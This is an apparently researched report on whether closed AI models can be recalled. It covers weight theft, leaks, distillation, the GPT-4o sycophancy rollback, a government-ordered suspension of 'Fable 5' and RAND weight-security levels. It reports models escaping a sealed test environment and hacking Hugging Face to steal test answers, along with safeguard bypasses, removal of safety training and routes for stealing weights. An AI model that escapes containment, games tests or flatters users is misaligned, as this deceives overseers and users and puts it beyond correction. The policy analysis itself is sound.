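# Can a closed AI model be recalled? Weight theft, leaks and distillation

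## What a developer can and cannot take back

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. What it can do depends almost entirely on its weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the output is useful. Larger models have billions of them. The weights are stored in files, which can be copied without removing the originals. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, or change its behaviour by training it further.

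Developers release models in two main ways. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. These are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. These closed models, which include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on the developer's own servers or on those of a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google.

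If a closed model misbehaves, its developer can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Developers lose that power when they publish the weights, which is one of the main reasons people give for treating open and closed releases differently. But the difference holds only while no copy or close imitation of the closed model exists outside the developer's control. Outsiders may steal the weights, an insider may leak them, and any customer can save the model's answers and use them to train another model.

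### Controls on a closed model and on an open one

Most of a closed developer's power comes from handling requests on its own servers. Each request arrives with credentials that identify an account. The servers add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the request and the model's answer for signs of harmful use and can block either. The customer receives only text.

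*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways a developer can restrict or withdraw a model. The developer can ban particular users or limit access to approved customers. It can also cap the number of requests, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, filter outputs, forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. The most drastic options are to pull the model from the market, disconnect the power to the machines that host it, or destroy its files. A developer can combine these measures, for example so that a hospital supplier keeps a service that the general public has lost.

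Refusal training, which teaches a closed model to decline dangerous requests, is part of the model's weights, while filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the weights gets only the refusal training of these safeguards, and can remove it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues got a similar effect with roughly a hundred training examples. That work took some skill, but by May 2026 the process had become much more accessible and more popular, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

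This kind of tampering is also possible with closed models. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model by training a private version on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Zhan and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, used such a service to strip the protections from a closed model. A developer that discovers this can delete the altered version and close the service, but Meta cannot delete a copy of Llama on somebody else's machine.

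The developer of an open-weight model has few remedies. It can publish a better version and take down the download page, but copies already downloaded will keep working. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes this as having "no undo button". Many users see this as a benefit. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that people who run a model themselves need not share their data with a third party, and that open weights take some control of the market away from a few large developers.

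### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

From here on, "recall" means withdrawing, restricting or replacing a model after release so that nobody can use the old version. Holding a model back before release is not a recall. OpenAI chose in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), so customers had no access to withdraw.

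The best-documented recall is a small one, of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to in early 2025. OpenAI updated the model from time to time without changing its name. In the last stage of training such an update, the company rates the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

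OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the technical name for this sort of flattery, and launched the new version.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version praised users lavishly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened the behaviour quickly because the weights did not have to change. On Monday it began replacing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because moving everyone at once risked breaking the service.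 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, and none of them had to install anything or agree to the change.

The withdrawal was complete. OpenAI had not published the weights of the April version, so users who preferred it had no way to run it. An open-weight developer in the same position could only have posted a corrected model and asked people to switch.

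The rollback did not remove the answers that the April version had already given. For about five days people had been reading them, saving them and in some cases presumably acting on them. One tester, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reprinted one from Bloomberg's report, and anyone can still read it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the update's hidden system prompt and compared it with the one OpenAI used after the rollback. A developer cannot recall saved text of this kind. That mattered little in this case because hardly anyone wanted to rebuild a sycophantic model, but if a withdrawn version were unusually good at something, its saved answers would be useful to people trying to recreate it.

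### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products that shared one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

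The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everybody. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m. Eastern, a little over four and a half hours after the order, the script first received an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

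The suspension lasted until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests by mistake than before. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer to regain access. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

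So a recall of a closed model can be very fast, even when the developer objects, as Anthropic did, but it can also be clumsy. The approved-customer lists that O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend would have allowed a narrower response, but they work only if a developer knows who its customers are. A recall is also easier when the model is new. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was shut down after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. Fable 5 had been out for three days and the GPT-4o update for less than a week. Switching off a model that businesses have built on for a year would be much more disruptive, and a developer might well hesitate to do it.

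Anthropic's objection raises a different problem. When it ran the tasks from the Amazon report on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order took a product off the market while the ability that prompted the order remained available in other models. Competitors can also reach the same abilities in time through their own work, without copying. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is called the closed model's lag.

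### Theft, leaks and distillation

In this report, "escape" means that a closed model's capability comes to exist somewhere its developer cannot withdraw it. This can happen in three ways.

Theft means taking the weights without permission, by breaking into the developer's systems or through an insider. The thief gets an exact copy of the model without the server-side safeguards. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, anyone who stole the weights of the restricted public product would also have had those of the less restricted one. Their copy would have kept running on the night of 12 June. The original weights stay on the developer's servers, and a thief who wants to use the model quietly has good reason not to reveal the theft, so the developer finds out only if its security staff spot the intrusion or the stolen model turns up later. How likely theft is depends on the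 attacker. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states.

In a leak, the weights reach outsiders through someone who had legitimate access to them, or by mistake. The copy is again exact, but many leaks differ from theft in how many people can get it. Once someone posts the files publicly, the closed model is in practice an open-weight one, even though its developer never chose to release it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe a hypothetical leak that harms another company. The weights of one firm's best model leak, and people use that model to devise attacks on the filters of a second firm's closed model. The second firm cannot patch the holes fast enough and has to take its own model off the market. A public leak is hard to miss, but one that passes among a few people may stay hidden as long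 as a theft.

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), requires no access to the teacher's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Someone can also distill a competitor's model without permission by sending many requests through the API, saving the answers, and training a student until it answers similar requests in a similar way. The student has its own weights and picks up some of the teacher's skills, roughly and to differing degrees. It has more to learn from if the saved text includes reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the training examples contain refusals, and whoever assembles the examples can leave those out.

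Distillation is the only one of the three routes that must go through the developer's own service. The requests come from accounts and leave records. Anthropic, for instance, kept customers' data on Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. But a request made to collect training data may look exactly like a student's homework question. Resellers known as transfer stations, grey-market businesses that pass other people's requests on to a closed model, also hide who sent them.

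| Route | Weights | Skills | Safeguards | Who ends up with it | Would the developer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Exact copy | All | Refusal training, which the thief can remove; no filters, monitoring or bans | The thief, and anyone the thief shares it with | Only if it detects the intrusion or the insider, or the model surfaces later |
| Leak | Exact copy | All | Refusal training, which any holder can remove; no filters, monitoring or bans | A few recipients, or everyone if somebody posts the files | Almost certainly if the files are public; perhaps not if they circulate privately |
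| Distillation | None | Some, approximately | Refusals only if the training examples include them; no filters, monitoring or bans | Whoever trains the imitator, and everyone if they publish its weights | Possibly, from patterns in its request logs |

Detection helps most while the theft or distillation is still under way. A developer that catches an intruder partway through copying the files can cut the connection. If it spots accounts collecting the model's answers to train an imitation, it can ban them, which limits the training data they get. Once the copying or training is complete, the developer can still warn others and perhaps go to court. Switching off its own model would take it away from paying customers without stopping the copy.

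## The argument that closed release is reversible

The case for treating open releases more strictly depends on what a developer can undo. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set it out in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4. They expected that some later models would be too dangerous to publish, because such models might help non-experts make biological weapons or help criminals attack power grids, but they did not claim this of any model of the time.

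### Irreversibility and testing before release

No round of testing finds every fault in a model. People can exploit a dangerous fault in a closed model until the developer notices and acts, but they can exploit the same fault in an open-weight model for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A mistake in testing therefore does more harm when the weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them has reason to test harder. The developer also gains by waiting, because it can publish a closed model later but cannot recall weights it has already published.

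Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem. People usually want security patches for ordinary software because the patches protect them. A safety update to an AI model often removes a function, and Seger and colleagues point out that users who liked that function, such as people who make nude art with an image generator, have a reason not to update. Someone who wants the model for fraud or hacking has even less reason to install the safer version.

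Seger and colleagues ask for stricter testing, with more red-teaming (paid attempts to make the model misbehave) and a release in stages. They also want developers to test the model as an attacker might alter it. Red-teamers should be able to fine-tune it before its release, since anyone will be able to do so afterwards. Users could easily disable the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.0, so for later versions its developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate images from the training data instead. If the risks still outweigh the benefits, Seger and colleagues want the developer to keep the weights private, at least at first, and give researchers and auditors supervised access.

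NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report on the same question, accepts that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed" but recommends no restrictions for the time being. NTIA had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to watch for specific dangers and prepare to act on them.

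Closed models serve as an early warning in that plan. NTIA expected open-weight models to match the abilities of the leading closed ones within months or years, and called this lag the "policymaking runway". Officials could test a closed model, learn what open models would soon be able to do, and intervene before the ability spread, since a later restriction could not remove it. NTIA also saw a weakness in its own approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already released, so they might not prove a danger until the dangerous model was out.

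The argument has changed little since. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) repeats that everything a developer does before release matters more because the release is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) illustrates the scale with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

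### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that publishing weights is irreversible, but argue that this adds to the danger only if the model helps people do harm that they could not do as easily without it. For example, a language model may describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but a public web page may do so too. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk, and measure it against closed models and older technology such as web search.

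Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing the risk of open models. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that risk exists without open models, and reviews the defences society already has. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study may still be right.

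They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had owned such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people with no special skill make such pictures on a phone, and releasing a safer model later would do nothing about those already in circulation. Irreversibility therefore matters a great deal for fake sexual images and rather little for security software.

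Later events have weakened the first verdict. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had used open models to find software flaws automatically. By September 2026 Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic competes with the model's developer, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, the method allows for a change in the verdict, since Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to shift as models and defences improved.

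They also argue that a fair comparison has to account for people sometimes getting around a closed model's safeguards. The developer can "in theory" cut off misuse, but it has to recognise the misuse first. An attacker looking for flaws in a program can send the same request as the engineer who maintains it. Supporters of recall also seldom consider that when a company retires a closed model, scientists who used it can no longer repeat their experiments.

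Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of marginal risk as a guide to release decisions. Their method does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only threats that somebody has already identified. The second limit is serious because the ability to recall a model is most useful against a danger that nobody foresaw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on release day cannot establish how much harm a model will do later, since users keep fine-tuning it. It proposes repeating the comparison whenever certain triggers occur. An open-weight developer would then learn that something had gone wrong, but the repeated comparison would not provide a way to withdraw the model.

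The choice of baseline can also hide a slow build-up of risk. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well, so by that measure the release added little. But if every developer compares its model with the last one somebody else published, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless. NTIA, which used marginal risk throughout its analysis, warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

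### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute became a public fight in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American ones. On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 22 other companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google.

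The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models are not safe by default either, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that keeping the best AI in a few companies creates a few points where a single failure does great damage, while open models let many more people look for faults and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The signatories also defend distillation as an ordinary and useful technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

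An incident that became public the same month supports part of this. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Nobody had stolen the models, but the incident shows that a closed developer can be slow to notice a serious failure. The newsletter still disagrees with the letter about misuse, arguing that closed developers can fix weaknesses as people discover them and that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders.

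Anthropic was the only leading AI company to refuse to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he repeated that nobody can withdraw weights after release. He also doubted that wide access always favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that people can judge from evidence whether open ones are riskier.

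Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and closed-model companies gain if rules hold back free competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, allege "regulatory capture", meaning that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies. The letter and the reply are also closer than the quarrel suggested, since neither side disputes that open release is permanent and Amodei's proposal would test closed models too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the choice as dependent on the model, because some models could enable serious misuse if open and others could concentrate a great deal of power if closed.

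### What has to be true for a recall to work

For a dangerous skill, the argument that closed release is reversible holds only if no copy of the weights has left the developer's control, nobody has trained an imitator that has the skill, and the developer discovers the danger while both of these are still true. If any of these conditions fails, a recall can still protect the developer's customers from a bad product, but people who might misuse the skill could still get it from the copy or the imitator.

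The withdrawn GPT-4o update met these conditions easily. A model that can break into banks would be less likely to meet them, because other people would want to copy it for the same skill that made its developer want to recall it.

The first two conditions can fail privately or publicly. In a private escape, a small group gets a copy and doesn't share it. The obvious case is a government whose spies steal the weights and which runs them in its own data centres. That government no longer depends on the developer for access, though ordinary criminals still do. In a public escape, anyone can download either the leaked original weights or an imitation of the model that its maker has published. A recall then does almost nothing to prevent misuse. A private escape can also become public later if the holder shares the files or another thief steals them.

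People who worry about different misusers will therefore disagree about how bad a given escape is. Amodei's main fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than its rivals, and the reply notes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for an army and a security service. A stolen copy held by such a government would be about as dangerous, even if the public never saw it. Amodei's second fear, that individuals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, depends much more on whether the public can get the model.

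### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show how quickly the value of a recall shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that thefts or leaks happen at a constant rate of h per year. The chance of an escape during a short fraction of a year is then roughly h times that fraction. Multiplying together the chances of no escape in each short period gives the chance that no copy has escaped after T years, which is e^(−hT).

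With h = 0.05, that chance is 95% after one year and 86% after three. With h = 0.2, it is 82% after one year and 55% after three. These figures are for one company, but several may have models with the same dangerous skill. If five companies each independently face a rate of 0.05, the chance that all of them keep their weights safe for a year is 78%.

Now suppose that a developer discovers the danger and recalls its model. Three numbers matter:

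- p is the probability that the weights have already escaped.
- r is the share of the dangerous skill that imitators already have, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
- L is the number of months, counted from the recall, until other developers reach the same skill through their own work.

If nothing has escaped, the recall keeps the skill out of circulation for L months. If the weights have escaped, it prevents nothing, which on average reduces the benefit to (1 − p)L. Imitators reduce what is left by the share of the skill they already have. The recall is then worth

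(1 − p)(1 − r)L months of prevented access.

| Illustrative case | p | r | L | Months of prevented access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1 | any | 8 | 0 |
| Perfect recall | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Some risk of escape, fairly good imitators | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8 | 2.9 |
| The same, with perfect security | 0 | 0.6 | 8 | 3.2 |
| The same, with no imitators | 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| The same as the third case, but a late discovery | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.1 |

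In the third case, the closed developer keeps an advantage over an open one, but only about a third of what one would expect if release were fully reversible. Perfect security would add just over a week to that advantage, while eliminating the imitators would add more than four months. This ordering depends on the numbers chosen. A developer with poor security and no imitators would gain more from perfect security.

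L can also be zero. Anthropic's tests during the Fable 5 suspension suggested that other models could already do what had alarmed the government. If so, the suspension had no value by this measure, however quickly Anthropic carried it out.

### Thresholds, correlated risks and the holder of the copy

The formula treats an imitator with 60% of a skill as 60% of the problem, but real harm may not scale that way. Designing a weapon could take a chain of steps that all have to succeed, so an imitator that fails at one of them would be no use to an attacker. Imitators would then not reduce the value of the recall, which would be 7.2 months. Other harms take very little skill. Seger and colleagues point out that an attacker may have to find only one critical flaw to disrupt a power grid or a water system. A handful of requests to a mediocre model might be enough for that, in which case a recall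 would have no value.

The figure of 2.9 months is better understood as an average over uncertainty about where the threshold lies, since it may not match either outcome. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between none of the skill and all of it, an imitator with 60% of the skill has a 60% chance of being good enough, and the average is again 2.9 months. Anyone who knows more about a particular threat should replace (1 − r) with the probability that existing imitators fall short of what that threat requires.

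The three numbers also depend on one another, since the best models attract both spies and imitators. Suppose that half of all closed models are obscure, with p = 0 and r = 0.3, and half are famous, with p = 0.2 and r = 0.9. The averages of p and r are still 0.1 and 0.6, as in the table. But recalling an obscure model is worth 5.6 months, and recalling a famous one is worth about three weeks. The average is 3.1 months, slightly higher than before, but it overstates the value of recalling the dangerous models if those are also the famous ones.

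L is also hard to separate from r. Amodei argues that distillation is part of the reason Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. If he is right, the observed lag between closed and open models already includes the help that imitators get from copying, so using that lag for L and then multiplying by (1 − r) would count the copying twice.

Finally, the formula counts months of prevented access regardless of whose access it is. Suppose that the only likely thief is a foreign intelligence service that would never share its copy. The 10% chance of theft then makes no difference to criminals, and the recall keeps the skill from them for 3.2 months on average. If the intelligence service has already stolen the model, the recall does nothing to stop it. The recall might even make matters worse, because the people who defend hospitals and banks would lose the model while the attacker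 kept using it. A developer that suspects this kind of theft may do better to restrict the public version but keep it running for defenders.

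## How well model weights are protected

The chance that somebody has already taken a closed model's weights (p in the calculation above) depends on who wants the model and how well its developer guards it. Nobody can observe p directly, so security specialists ask which attackers a given set of defences would stop. In late 2026, the leading AI companies' defences seem able to stop most criminals, but not a determined foreign government.

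### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, provides the usual standard for judging how well weights are protected. They interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at companies that build the most capable models, six government specialists in information security and two experts on insider threats. They also drew on published research and accounts of past break-ins. The report is a careful collection of expert opinion and gives no measured rate of break-ins at AI companies.

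"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 methods that could help an attacker reach a model's weights. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret.

| Category | Methods | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software, whether known or undiscovered |
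| Compromising credentials | 4 | Getting hold of a legitimate user's access, for example by trickery |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a configuration mistake or a less protected copy |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and learning from the model's own answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines that have no internet connection |
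| Physical access | 7 | Entering buildings or handling equipment, up to armed break-in and military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through the company's suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, blackmailing or planting staff |

Distillation is among the AI-specific methods, even though it leaves the weights where they are.

The experts then estimated how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker, assuming a target with ordinary commercial defences. They judged that eight methods were probably out of reach for amateurs and criminals but feasible for state agencies. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. Each estimate covers a single operation, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had a hypothetical 2% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

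Each class of attacker has a matching security level. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it and adds new ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, restricted access to sensitive files | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | No set number |
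| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, approval by more than one person | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

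SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority a government gives to stealing the model. SL4 is meant to stop operations that the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful they prioritize most. The same agency can run both kinds. If a model becomes valuable enough to be one of those top targets, its developer needs better security to keep the risk of theft from rising.

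In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. It did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products then on sale. This is a particular problem for closed models on the market, because they have to answer requests from the internet, while a company can keep an unreleased model on machines with no outside connection. Even the SL5 benchmark exempts such production use from complete isolation. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and let other machines use them only through a narrow interface.

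The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale is therefore a more reliable guide to stopping ordinary hackers than to stopping the governments that worry people most.

### The size of the files

Weights are in one respect easier to guard than most secrets, because the files are very large. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

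Copying the weights takes 8NB/R seconds, where N is the number of parameters, B is the number of bytes per parameter, and R is the transfer speed in bits per second.

| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |
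| 20 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 20 gigabytes | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days |

A company that limits outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights take three months instead of an evening, which gives its security staff more time to notice. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls.

A limit on outgoing data need not affect customers much, because text takes up little space. A model that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of words) per second for one customer sends roughly 400 bytes per second, so a 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry answers to about 300 customers at once. A large service that produces a million tokens per second sends about 32 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in under three days. The company cannot set a total limit below that rate without cutting off customers. A thief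 who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about 290 days to move a terabyte.

Figures like these may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A tight limit is less disruptive when it applies to each group of machines running a copy of the model than when it applies to the whole service. But an intruder may then be able to use several groups at once, and ten of them at 1 megabit each would cut the 93 days to about nine.

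Slowing a theft also helps only if someone notices it. Most advanced groups that break into networks and stay there go undiscovered for years, according to RAND, and 93 days is short by comparison. Small models get much less protection than large ones, as the last row of the table shows.

Some thefts would not use the network, since a terabyte of weights fits on a drive that a person can carry out of a building. Developers also have to move weights quickly, for example when they open a new data centre, and an insider might misuse the fast connection set up for this. A limit on network transfers at one site also does not protect a copy held at another site with weaker security.

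Limits on data volume do almost nothing against distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them actually improves the student model, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At 100 kilobytes each, which would be long for a conversation, 10,000 transcripts would total 1 gigabyte and take 2.2 hours to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection.

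RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level protection scale to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, and lists 44 methods of attack. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because some can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and others are scattered across code, documents and people's memories. Someone who steals them does not get the closed model but may need less time to build one as good, which would shorten L in the earlier calculation and make a recall less useful.

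### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently confirm the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that resisting a state as capable as China would take far stronger security.

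The story appeared two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. The companies can restrict who reads those discoveries, but a government that stole the weights of the models used to make them might be able to make the same discoveries.

Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because SL3 includes many controls that an outsider cannot inspect, such as who may approve access to the weights and how closely staff watch the logs. Without seeing these controls, an assessor could rate a company too low or too high. The objection matters less to the question of state attackers, because Anthropic had already said much the same as RAND about them.

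Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is, the appendix says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against those attackers, though it has presumably not inspected its rivals' defences.

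Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two treat insiders differently. SL3 has to cover RAND's third class of attacker, which includes insiders in general. ASL-3 at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It put the standard into force later that month. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, so the reported rating of "at or just below" fits Anthropic's documents fairly well.

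Some insiders do not work for the developer. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, and those companies' staff may be able to reach the weights. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a model's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. It also argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams at those same companies and probably could not. The August risk report acknowledges the related difficulty that Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

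ai.rud.is lists ten controls from the August report. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly login checks for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten. Publishing them might well have helped an attacker, but without them an outsider cannot tell how complete the controls are.

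Some of the basic work is also recent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after its security team decided that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic had already published plans in October 2024 to replace permanent high-level access to weights with temporary permission.

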